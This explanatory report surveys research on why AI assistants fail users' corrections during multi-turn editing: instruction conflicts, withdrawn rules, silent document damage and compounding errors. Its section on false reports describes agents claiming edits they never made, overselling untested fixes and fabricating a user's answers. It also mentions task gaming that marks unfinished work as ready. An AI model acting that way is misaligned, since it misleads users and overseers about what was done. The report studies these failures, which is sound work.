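Developers try to train models to rank instructions, with the operator (the company running the product) above the user and the user above text in files. In practice, the order in which instructions appear also matters. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested an operator's instruction against a conflicting one that came later. When both were embedded in realistic text, models followed the later instruction more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

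A user's early instruction may be vulnerable in the same way. If she asks the assistant to leave section 3 alone and later pastes in a style guide that says to shorten every section, the assistant may shorten section 3 too. This is an inference from conflicts with operators, and a conflict does not always reduce compliance. When McMillan put a contradictory instruction in a second file, compliance with the original was 64.1%, compared with 63.7% without the contradiction.

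The effect of trained defaults is harder to test. One of Myung's models wrote thirteen sentences about the Byzantine Empire despite the five-sentence rule. It may have returned to a habit of thorough answers, but the question also asked for the empire's entire rise and fall. McMillan's marker is something the agent never writes by default, so every omission looks like a return to habit, whatever caused it. An experiment could isolate the effect of habit by comparing instructions that go against a model's habits with equally demanding ones that don't. Until then, the idea that models return to their defaults is plausible but mostly inferred.

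Models can also keep following instructions that the user has withdrawn. In *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026), users added, changed and withdrew rules over four to eight turns. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, obeyed 89% of current rules in the first turn and 65% in the eighth. It kept following withdrawn rules about 11% of the time.

This makes it harder to interpret a message like "JUST PUT IT BACK", which could reasonably mean that the user no longer wants any of the edits. The assistant has to work out which of her earlier instructions still apply. *When Instructions Change* (2026) describes training models to do this, and the largest model gained 14.7 points on multi-turn measures and 8.6 on single-turn ones. But a model can identify which instructions apply and still follow the wrong ones. After one stage of Varshney and Yadav's training, a model could list the current and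 withdrawn rules correctly in 92% of turns on familiar kinds of rule, yet it followed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as before.

Some instructions are unclear from the start. *DIAL* (2026) opens with an invented example in which a user asks for a short answer, gets a two-word reply and complains that it is too short. None of these experiments measures how often real instructions that seemed ignored were actually misunderstood.

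### Why repeating an instruction can fail

Repeating an instruction puts a new copy at the end of the context. That should help most when a summary has dropped the original or when the original is far back. In the inbox experiment, restating the rule in the first message after compaction cut unauthorised deletions from 30 sessions in 100 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional emails and spam, and a restated rule would conflict with that plan.

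Repeating an instruction also doesn't settle a conflict between instructions. If the assistant rewrote section 3 because it prioritized tightening the prose, and the user repeats "leave section 3 unchanged", the two requests still conflict. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) tested the same instructions about working methods in four arrangements. Compliance was 26% when the instructions appeared only in a tool's description and 65% when the experimenters repeated them, so about a third of attempts still failed. The content of an instruction explained four times as much of the variation in compliance as its placement.

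Repeating an instruction doesn't clear up a misunderstanding either. Typing "JUST PUT IT BACK" a second time gives the assistant no more information about what "it" means.

Wang and colleagues found that repeating a rule in more turns before compaction made the summary more likely to keep it, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 turns. Calling the rule an important constraint raised one summariser's retention only from 24% to 38%.

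Some reminders make the problem worse. Varshney and Yadav gave Llama-3.1-8B an accurate list of rules before each reply. The model followed withdrawn rules 14.8% of the time when the list contained only current rules, and 38.0% of the time when it also named the withdrawn ones under a heading that said not to follow them. Naming the unwanted behaviour made it more common in this small model, and many corrections also name the behaviour they are meant to stop. Larger models may handle such a list better.

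## False reports of edits and silent damage to documents

A user can only repeat an ignored instruction if she knows the assistant ignored it. In turn 2 of the example session, the assistant said it had restored section 3 when it hadn't, so the user had no reason to complain again until she reread the section.

An assistant can misreport its work in three ways. It may claim a change it did not make, as in turn 2. It may claim that a change works without testing it, as when a coding agent says it fixed a bug but never ran the program. Or it may do silent damage by changing something without mentioning it, as with the switch from "organisation" to "organization" in turn 3. The user can catch a missing change by looking at the passage, and an untested fix by running the program. To catch silent damage, she has to compare the whole document with the previous version, because she doesn't know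 where to look.

If an assistant says an untested change works and it turns out to work, the claim isn't a false report of an edit. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the AI research lab Transluce's study of 8,600 coding-agent sessions, still counts the claim as "overselling", which covers any statement that would make a reasonable user think the work is more complete or better tested than the log supports.

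### Hard cases

Suppose the assistant restores the original section 3 in turn 2 and says so, but brings back the rewritten version in turn 5 while working on section 4. The statement in turn 2 was true at the time. The overwriting in turn 5 is silent damage, and any later statement that section 3 is in its original form is a false report, even if the assistant is only repeating what it said earlier. Someone who checked only the final document would wrongly conclude that the statement in turn 2 was false.

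A chat assistant with no access to the user's file can only return text. When it says "I've restored section 3", it means the version in its reply, so the statement can be true even though the user's own copy stays the same until she pastes the new text in. "I've saved the changes to your report" would be false whatever the reply contained, because the assistant couldn't save anything.

Some claims of success have partial support. In one session that Transluce describes, a user complained that a link was missing from a web page. The agent deployed the code, tested other parts of the feature and listed the link under "Verified working", although it couldn't get past a login to check the page. It had written the link into the page layout and the deployment had succeeded, so the link was probably there. Transluce counts this as overselling but marks it as a close call.

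An agent can also describe an edit correctly and still mislead. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests how agents respond when someone wrongly says that their work is out of date or mistaken. In one case, a finance worker pastes in a line claiming that an approved exchange rate has moved from 0.92 to 0.88. GPT-5.6-Sol had the file changed and reported that it now reflected the "live Treasury snapshot". The file did contain 0.88, but the pasted line was the agent's only evidence for the source. Grok-4.5 accepted the same claim and told a second agent to make the edit, but the session ended before the file changed.

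How much an assistant needs to report depends on the edit. An assistant asked to tighten prose doesn't need to list every adverb it cut. The American spelling needed a mention because it went against the user's request.

### How these failures arise

A model writes a report of its work the way it writes any other text, by producing words that are likely given the context, and it can do this without checking the document. After a user asks it to restore a section, a likely reply is that the section has been restored, whether or not it has.

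A report can have no basis at all. In another of Transluce's sessions, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a software plan, but its question tool was broken and returned an empty answer to all sixteen questions. The agent recorded a specific choice for each one and saved the results as the user's decisions. The user then asked where the answers had come from. A single case can't show how often this happens.

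Overlooked tool errors are a second cause, and the evidence for them is more extensive. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) used language models to review complete sessions between coding agents and simulated users. In 32 sessions with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the file-editing tool failed 41 out of 194 times. The agent sometimes reported that all checks had passed when the log recorded failures, and in one session the fix it claimed to have made was missing from the final code. The errors were available to the model, but it is unclear from the logs whether it missed them or considered them and reported success anyway.

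Training may also contribute. If the people or programs that score a model's answers can't tell whether it did the work, they may reward answers that merely look complete. This is plausible, but the studies here don't test it. *Why do models task game* describes a task that could be used to study it, in which an agent has to make a chart load in under 150 milliseconds without spoiling its appearance. The project's automatic checks cover neither requirement, so the agent can mark unfinished work as ready. If a model did so, researchers would know that it takes the shortcut, but not whether training taught it to. They would need to train two versions of the same model with different rewards and compare their reports to find out.

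Silent damage happens because a chat assistant asked to fix one sentence often returns the whole document. It has to regenerate even the words it wasn't asked to change, and it can alter any of them. The DELEGATE-52 benchmark provides the best evidence of how much content models lose when they rewrite documents.

### Measuring damage with reversible edits

To measure damage, a researcher normally needs a correct version of the edited document, which someone has to write for each task. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) avoided this work in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* by using reversible edits. In one task, a model splits a charity's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense, then merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the merged ledger matches the original, so any difference in content is damage.

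DELEGATE-52 contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and film subtitles. Each test consists of ten round trips, or 20 edits. For each edit, the model starts a new session and receives the current documents, an instruction and some related files it doesn't need.

For each field, a program scores how much of the original content survives, out of 100. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score, and the tips for 20%. Reordering the ingredients doesn't lower the score, but changing 200 grams of butter to 800 does.

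All 19 models damaged the documents, losing half of the content on average. The three best lost about a quarter. The table shows their scores and those of GPT-4o, an older model, along with the share of tests in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Tests with a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
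| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

A document typically came through some round trips almost intact and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one, rather than declining steadily as the averages suggest. These large drops account for about 80% of the damage. The better models were no better at avoiding small errors, but their large drops came later and less often. Weaker models did most of their damage by deleting content, whereas the best models did most of theirs by introducing errors into content they kept.

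Results varied widely by field. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved essentially everything, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a score of 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields. Scores were also lower on longer documents. GPT-5.4 finished at 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000.

Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding, but the scores provide little evidence that one error makes the next more likely. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% of the content in the first round trip. If it had kept the same share of what was left in each of the other nine, it would have finished with 0.943¹⁰, or about 56%, but it finished with 71.5%, so the damage slowed. Compounding is still possible, because fragile documents may have been damaged early while sturdier ones kept the average up. But the simplest reading is that errors accumulated without making later ones more likely.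 Each edit had its own session, so an error could carry over only through the damaged document, not through the conversation.

### Does rewriting the whole document cause the damage?

Four GPT models did worse when Laban and colleagues let them run code and read and write files, even though these tools allow targeted edits. Scores fell by about six points on average, and by three for GPT-5.4.

This is weaker evidence against the rewriting explanation than it seems, because the models often still wrote files out themselves instead of using code. GPT-4.1 used code for only 10% of its edits and GPT-5.4 for 45%. Code could also do only part of the work in these tasks, since sorting expenses into types takes some judgement about each entry. The rewriting explanation remains plausible but unproven. A better test would have one model make the same small edit in two ways, once by rewriting the whole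 document and once by replacing only the relevant passage.

The benchmark also doesn't imply that an ordinary editing session ruins a quarter of a document. Splitting and merging a ledger affects nearly every line, and tasks like this proved harder than local edits. The tests don't separate damage to passages the model was supposed to change from damage to those it should have left alone. They also don't record what the model would have told a user, so they can't show whether it would have disclosed the damage. Microsoft's follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, calls DELEGATE-52 a stress test and notes that commercial products can limit such damage with extra checks and specialised tools.

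The models in the study date from March 2026 or earlier, and there appear to be no published DELEGATE-52 scores for newer models. Newer models probably do better, given that the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a related benchmark that includes a slightly later model, set agents 210 tasks involving Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. A program checked whether the agent had made the requested changes and left certain other parts intact. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding tool Codex with written guidance on each file format, passed 67.1% of the tasks. An agent also failed if it left out a requested change, so the remaining third is not a rate of silent damage. But destructive editing, such as turning structured content into plain text or breaking formulas and tables, was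 one of three common patterns of failure.

The software around the model made a large difference. GPT-5.5 passed only 13.8% of the tasks when it had to use a fixed set of document commands and couldn't write its own code. Restricting an agent to ready-made editing tools therefore doesn't guarantee careful edits.

### How often assistants overstate their work

Estimates of how often assistants misreport their work range from almost never to half the time. The highest comes from Podivilov and colleagues, who ran 16 coding tasks twice, once with a relaxed simulated user and once with a mildly rude one. GPT-5.4 reviewed the sessions to assess how pleasant Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was to work with, and found inaccurate, overstated or poorly supported claims about progress in 16 of the 32.

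Gemini isn't typical, though. It scored 50 out of 100 for pleasantness, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 92 in the same software. The count also depends on what the reviewer is asked to assess. When the same reviewer checked the same sessions for avoidable mistakes, it found overstated or unverifiable claims about testing in 13, and when it assessed the end results, it flagged unreliable testing or reporting in seven.

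Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, used a much narrower test. Fourteen combinations of model and software each completed 18 short coding runs. A program compared each agent's final message with the log of commands it had run. The program flagged runs in which the agent said the tests passed without having run any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. It flagged five runs by Google's Gemini CLI and two by Claude Code. Most of the others had no flagged runs.

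Eighteen clean runs are only modestly reassuring, because an agent that did one of these things 15% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of a clean record.

Transluce used a language model to look for overselling in real sessions from its own staff and from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions that Baumann and colleagues assembled. The model found at least one oversold claim in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions, but in only 5.7% of the staff sessions. Severe cases, in which the false claim was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences, made up 1.8% and 0.1%, respectively. A second model had to argue against each severe verdict before it was accepted.

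| Source | Sessions | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podivilov and colleagues | 32 tests of one model | Inaccurate, overstated or poorly supported claim | 50% |
| Transluce, SWE-chat | 4,788 real sessions | Any oversold claim | 34.7% |
| Transluce, own staff | 3,627 real sessions | Any oversold claim | 5.7% |
| Parikh, Gemini CLI | 18 short tests | Three mismatches with the log | 28% |
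| Parikh, Claude Code | 18 short tests | Three mismatches with the log | 11% |

Much of the spread comes from what each study counts. Parikh's program checks for three specific mismatches. Transluce counts a single unsupported remark about a side issue, even if the main work is sound and the agent corrects the remark later. That suits a measure of how often agents mislead users at all, but most of those cases will have done the user little harm. In the same sessions, changing the threshold alone moved the result between 34.7% and 1.8%.

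The SWE-chat rate is six times the rate for Transluce's staff. Both rates come from the same instructions, so different definitions can't explain the gap. Session length might, since a longer session gives an agent more chances to oversell. The two groups may also have given their agents different work or used different models. Within SWE-chat, the rate was 34.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17.4% for Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.7 accounted for only 46 sessions, and Transluce warns against comparing models that did different tasks.

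*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* measures inaccurate self-reports as a share of the problems developers objected to, not of sessions, so its figure can't be compared directly with the others.

None of these numbers measures how often assistants claim edits they never made. Most combine such claims with untested fixes and exaggerated progress, and all concern coding agents. The rate might be higher or lower for someone editing a report in a chat window.

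### The cost of checking

A false report can waste a lot of the user's time even if the assistant never makes another. Suppose she needs ten minutes to check section 3, and would lose three hours if she sent the client a version her lawyer hasn't approved. At first she assumes that one in 50 of the assistant's statements about its edits is false. She would then lose an average of 180 ÷ 50 = 3.6 minutes by trusting a statement, so checking isn't worth it. After turn 2, she raises her estimate to one in five. She would now lose 36 minutes on average, so she checks every time.

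The assistant may be as reliable in turn 3 as it was in turn 1, but the user now spends ten more minutes checking each reply, including the correct ones. Checking stops being worthwhile only when fewer than one statement in 18 is false. If she judges by the session so far, it takes more than 17 true reports to outweigh one false one, so her caution will outlast most sessions.

Silent damage makes each check take longer, since she has to read the whole report, not just section 3. Software that highlights the differences between two versions would make the change to "organization" easy to spot. It helps less when the assistant has legitimately edited every paragraph and one wrong figure is among hundreds of harmless changes. Some damage doesn't show on the page. If an agent replaces a spreadsheet formula with its current result, the sheet looks the same until someone changes one of the inputs.

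Checking a sample of the replies is also less informative than it seems, because severe errors are rare. In DELEGATE-52, GPT-5.4 completed the first round trip without a large drop in 86% of tests, but more than half of the tests had one by the end. A user who finds nothing wrong in the first few replies may become less careful just before a severe error. An assistant could do some of this checking by rereading the document before describing it, although Jiang and colleagues found that agents often accepted plausible-looking results without checking the underlying calculations or structure.

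A user who no longer trusts the assistant can also cause new errors, because she may glance at a correct section, misremember the original and complain that it is still wrong. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, GPT-5.6-Sol responded to false accusations by admitting the supposed mistake and damaging correct work in 35.18% of runs.

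## Whether one failure makes the model's next failure more likely

Testing the first premise requires experiments that hold the task constant. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) reports the best-known of these, which measured how much worse a model performs when it receives an instruction bit by bit. Later studies tested the premise more directly by changing the assistant's own earlier replies.

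### One instruction in several pieces

Laban and colleagues took instructions that models could already carry out and split them into pieces, which they call shards. One of the instructions is a school maths problem that asks how long it will take Jay to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the 2025 version of the paper, this becomes five short messages. The first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The others add that he is preparing to fight his sister, how many snowballs he makes an hour, how many he wants, and how fast they melt.

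A language model split each instruction into pieces and reworded them so that each made sense alone. To check that nothing had been lost, the researchers gave models all the pieces at once, both in order and shuffled. They dropped any instruction for which the models' score on the pieces was less than 80% of their score on the original, and they reviewed the rest by hand.

In the main test, GPT-4o-mini plays the user and reveals at most one piece of information per turn. It picks the piece that best fits the conversation, so an assistant that asks how many snowballs Jay needs should get that number next. The assistant isn't told that more information is coming. It can answer at any point, and the conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out. Each conversation is scored on its best answer, so the assistant gets several chances instead of the one it would get with a single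 message.

The six tasks were writing Python functions, database queries and calls to other software, solving maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents with citations. The fifteen models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was then among the strongest. Each model attempted about 100 instructions per task, ten times in each format, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. The table shows GPT-4.1's average scores.

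| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The middle column is a control for whether the rewording lost information, which would have lowered scores there too. Across all the models, scores in that column stayed at 95.1% of the original level. When the pieces came one per turn, every model did worse on every task, and scores fell by an average of 39%. This figure averages relative drops, so GPT-4.1's fall from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries counts as a loss of about half.

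Spreading a task over several turns doesn't by itself cause the loss. The researchers also gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a German document two sentences at a time, asking each time for a translation of everything so far. Both models did about as well as when they got the whole document at once. A new fact about the snowballs can change the whole answer, but new sentences in a translation task only add to it.

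### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average can mean that a model has stopped being able to do some tasks, or that it now does them only some of the time. Laban and colleagues separate the two by using the ten runs of each instruction. If S is the set of scores from those runs, on a scale from 0 to 100, then

aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

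Aptitude is roughly the score in a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. The researchers average both over all the instructions.

One of their examples shows how the measures work. A model attempts ten instructions ten times each, and every answer scores 100 or 0. When it receives each instruction in full, it solves nine of them every time and never solves the tenth. Its average and aptitude are both 90, and its unreliability is 0.

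Splitting the instructions could lower the average to 60 in at least two ways. The model might solve six instructions every time and the other four never, which lowers its aptitude to 60 and leaves its unreliability at 0. Or it might solve three instructions in six runs out of ten, another six in seven runs out of ten, and the last one never. The average is again (3 × 60 + 6 × 70 + 0) ÷ 10 = 60. But for each of the first nine instructions the 90th percentile is 100 and the 10th is 0, so aptitude stays at 90 and unreliability rises from 0 to 90.

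The actual results were closer to the second case. Splitting the instructions cut aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same instruction scored about 50 points apart.

Aptitude and unreliability are coarse measures when answers are simply right or wrong. Both are 100 on an instruction whether the model solves it in eight runs out of ten or only two. A model could therefore get much worse without either number changing, and a small fall in aptitude doesn't mean that an ordinary run is nearly as good as before.

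Splitting an instruction into just two pieces can make a model much less reliable. On 31 of the more complex instructions, GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 when the instruction was given whole, 49 when it was split in two and 71 when it was split into eight.

Small early differences seem to matter a great deal. Models normally choose each word partly at random. Turning this randomness down to its minimum reduced GPT-4o's unreliability to 2.8 on whole instructions, but unreliability stayed at about 30 on split ones, even with the simulated user's randomness turned down too. The little variation that remains at that setting can't grow much within a single reply, but over several turns, one different word in the first reply can change the rest of the conversation.

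### Early answers and what they leave behind

In the snowball problem, a model that answers after the fourth message will answer three hours, because 60 ÷ 20 = 3. The fifth message adds that snowballs melt, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and the right answer is five hours. By then, the context already contains "three hours" and the working behind it.

Laban and colleagues found signs that one failure makes the next more likely in the Python and maths tasks, where models varied in how soon they answered. Conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first answered in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first answered in the last fifth. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because a conversation stops once an answer is right. If its length counts only the turns that took place, every conversation with a correct first answer falls in the last group.

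The answers also grew during split conversations, ending up between 20% and 300% longer than answers to the whole instruction in one message. Models may have been adding to their old answers when they should have started again. The lengths of correct programs support this. They averaged 850 characters after a split conversation and 668 after a single message, even though they met the same requirements.

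When the same model was given the same instruction, conversations with longer replies scored lower. The fifth of conversations with the shortest average replies scored 40.7, and the fifth with the longest scored 35.6. The researchers suspect that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user asked for. Because the instruction was the same, its difficulty can't explain the gap, but the model might also write longer replies when a conversation is already going badly.

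Models also made less use of the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents in each turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to the newest documents and 13% to those from the first turn, but only 8% each to those from the second and third. This pattern resembles the position effects found in long texts, and it can occur without an earlier failure.

The model's own wrong answers are only one of several possible causes of the 39% drop. Measuring how much they contribute requires changing those answers while keeping the rest of the conversation the same.

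### Errors put into the history on purpose

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* does this with a task so easy that most models almost never fail it on the first turn. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the user names a word, and the model has to add its number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

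The experimenters replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, chose how many of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history contains no errors, any decline since the first turn must come from the length of the conversation. If accuracy at turn 100 falls further as the share of errors rises, the errors must be responsible, because the number of turns is the same. Hidden differences between tasks can't explain the result, because the experimenters set the share of errors themselves.

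Both effects appeared. Large models that answered without reasoning first, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, so length alone barely affected them. But they still became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that it arises because models learn largely by predicting the most likely continuation of a text. After a page of wrong sums, that may be another wrong sum. The researchers also report self-conditioning in agents doing simulated shopping and household tasks.

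By contrast, when Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their accuracy stayed the same at turn 100 even if every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that rewarding correct results in training may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. They also suggest that the model may approach each turn afresh because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. The reasoning they inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting earlier history also helped models without reasoning, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

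It is unclear how often models can escape earlier failures this way. A model can ignore its old totals because the user's messages contain everything it needs to redo the sum. But an assistant that has been editing a report for an hour can't ignore its earlier drafts, since the user wants to keep most of the edits in them. The two reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39% of their scores when instructions came in pieces, about as much as the other models. Their replies were also a third longer, which left more room for assumptions.

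### Taking the assistant's replies out

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured the effect of the earlier replies by removing them from finished conversations and checking whether the ending changed. They used split instructions for the same six tasks and five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They ran each conversation normally, then replayed the user's messages with "Acknowledged" in place of every assistant reply except the last, which the model wrote again.

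In the four tasks with right or wrong answers, 595 of 1,924 conversations originally failed. Replacing the replies turned 303 of these failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of the 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures. Overall, the success rate rose from 69% to 75%.

The rescue rate overstates the harm done by the old replies, because some of the failed conversations would have succeeded on a second try. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-14B, a small open model, rewrite the last reply in 40 of its conversations, once with its old replies intact and once with the neutral replies in their place. Scores were 36 points higher with the neutral replies, so a second try can't account for the whole gain. But the researchers had selected these conversations for the test, and the gain may be larger or smaller in others.

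The shorter history doesn't seem to explain the gain either. In 264 conversations, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until it matched the original reply's word count. The average gain was 6.8 points with the padding and 6.9 without it.

The benefit varied widely by task and averaged only 2.7 points across all tasks and models. Removing the replies raised scores by 22 points when the model had to call other software, but lowered them by 13 points when it had to write a program. A draft program probably contains a good deal of sound work that the model can reuse, and replacing the draft with a neutral word discards that work. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 15 points lower without its own replies.

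Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of them, but they tried about six per conversation, and any of these could have improved the result by chance. In a more informative comparison with unedited replays of Qwen3-14B, 57 of 219 replacements improved the score, 35 lowered it and 127 made no difference. The reply's distance from the final request hardly mattered.

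This experiment removes good replies along with bad ones, so it measures the effect of everything the assistant wrote, not just its failures. Still, a large share of the failures depended on something the assistant had written earlier.

Conversations with split instructions are artificial, and a study of real chats found a milder effect. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, took conversations from public logs and had four models answer the user's later messages with and without the assistant's earlier replies. A language model compared the answers and rated those written without the earlier replies modestly worse in quality but about as relevant. The difference was small partly because 36.4% of users' later messages made sense on their own, so the history added little. One-sentence summaries of the earlier replies often worked better than the full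 text.

Huang and colleagues also looked for what they call context pollution, in which an error or habit from an earlier reply carries over into a new one. Using a language model, they found it in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%), across 39.3% of the conversations. In one example, which may not have come from GPT-5.2, a user asked for code that grouped data by one method and later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting that suited only the first method, which introduced a bug.

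The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and all 96 cases of the three main types disappeared. They take this as evidence that the content of the replies was the cause, rather than the length of the context. But the result was almost inevitable, because a model can't carry over an error from a reply that is no longer there. The new answers might also have been wrong in other ways. When the researchers removed the assistant's replies from split maths problems, which have an answer key, models recovered part of the accuracy they had lost.

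### When the user changes the request

Real users also change their minds, which leaves answers to an old request in the context. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested the effect of this with conversations built from existing test problems. By the last turn, the user's request always matches the original problem, so the original answer key still applies. Before that, the user may hold back a detail, give a value and later revise it, or ask for a related task. The table shows how often GPT 5.5 got the final answer right.

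| | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request at once | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Two details revealed later | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Two details revised | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Two changes of task | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Two of each | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

Revising a detail is the closest thing here to a correction, and it had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy fell by two to four points on three tasks and rose on the fourth, where four points is only two of 50 problems. So an outdated answer in the context does limited harm if the user clearly states which detail has changed. However, the outdated answers weren't failures, and may have been good answers to what the user wanted at the time.

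Changing the task hurt performance more in maths and database queries, apparently because the model lost track of what the user wanted. Tack and colleagues had GPT 5.1 state the user's current request after each turn of the maths conversations. It was right 96% of the time in conversations with two revisions and 82% of the time in those with two changes of task.

They also found that difficulty lowers accuracy more when the request changes during the conversation. The database problems come with an optional hint. Withholding it lowered GPT 5.5's accuracy by 3.6% when the whole request came at once, and by 9.0% when the request changed along the way. This complicates the difficulty effect, because a long conversation may also do more harm on hard tasks.

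### How closely these tests resemble a loop

The simulated user in the original experiment mostly added pieces of the instruction without saying that the last answer was wrong. It rarely sent messages that read like corrections, and the researchers had not asked for them. A real correction tells the model that its last reply was wrong, which could reduce the error's influence on the next reply. The evidence on this is mixed, since recognising a bad draft helped only some of the models in *Contextual Drag*. None of the experiments with split instructions compares the same correction with and without the failed reply that prompted it.

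Simulated users are also unlike people, and it isn't obvious which way this biases the results. Laban and colleagues think their test understates the problem, because real users misunderstand things, give up, or ask for the impossible. But real users also rarely split a request into the smallest possible pieces. Laban and colleagues cite a study in which people had a complete instruction to pass on through a chat window, and they revealed all of it 34% of the time. So people often hold something back, but many will experience a milder version of what the test simulates.

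Newer models do better, though the improvement is uneven. In new runs, Li and colleagues measured how many points out of 100 each model lost when the same instructions came in pieces.

| Model | Points lost |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

These losses are in points, so they can't be compared with the 39% relative drop in the original study. The set-ups also differ, since GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original. Within the new runs, the two most recent models lost the least, but their losses were still well above zero. The results from Tack and colleagues are also uneven. GPT 5.5 lost only three points in maths but 19 in search when it was given two details late. Stronger models have appeared since and may well lose less.

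Finally, an earlier error can be useful. The model can learn something about the problem from a program that crashes, especially if the user pastes in the error message, and most of the program's lines may be fine. This would fit the finding that removing earlier replies hurt performance in programming. The model cannot learn this way in the running-total task, because nothing in the conversation shows which totals were wrong. The task is a good test of whether errors can lead to more errors, but a poor guide to how often they do when a user points them out.

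### How far the premise holds

An earlier failure can cause a later one in two ways. The model may become more prone to fresh mistakes, as in self-conditioning, or it may keep building on the old one. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives an example of the second. An assistant takes "not before 6 p.m." to mean before 6 p.m. and so rules out the flight the user wants. Every flight it proposes after that will be wrong, even if it makes no further mistakes.

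The evidence for fresh mistakes is clear but narrow. It comes mainly from models that answer without reasoning, and the reasoning models in the same study did not show the effect. Many current assistants reason before they answer, so this form of compounding may already matter less than it did in 2025. The evidence for inherited mistakes is less clear, but it covers newer models and a wider range of tasks. Inherited mistakes are also the more likely problem for someone editing a document, because each draft starts from the last.

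The first premise is therefore true as a tendency, with exceptions. A model's earlier replies can cause its next failure even when the task stays the same, and often did in the experiments with split instructions. But almost half of the failures in those experiments still occurred without the earlier replies, so a hard task or scattered instructions can be enough to cause a failure. One in seven successes became failures when the replies were removed, so a long history sometimes helps the user.

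The example session combines these conditions. By turn 3, the context contains the approved wording of section 3 and two wrong versions of it. The assistant could ignore its drafts and copy the section from the user's first message, much as the reasoning models could recalculate the total from scratch. But it needs those drafts for the other five sections, where its edits were what she wanted. It has to reject one part of its earlier work and keep the rest, which none of these experiments tests directly.

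## How people respond when a correction fails

After turn 2 of the example session, the failed correction was in the model's context, and the user knew about it too. The second premise of the argument for compounding is that a failed correction changes how the user feels and what she writes next. Evidence that people get angry supports only the claim about feelings.

### Repair in ordinary conversation

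People often misunderstand each other and usually sort it out within seconds, which linguists call repair. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) found that listeners in informal conversations across 12 languages signalled a problem about once every 1.4 minutes. A listener can say "huh?", ask about one part ("who?") or offer a guess for the speaker to confirm ("you mean Tuesday?"). People tend to use the most specific signal they can, which saves the speaker work.

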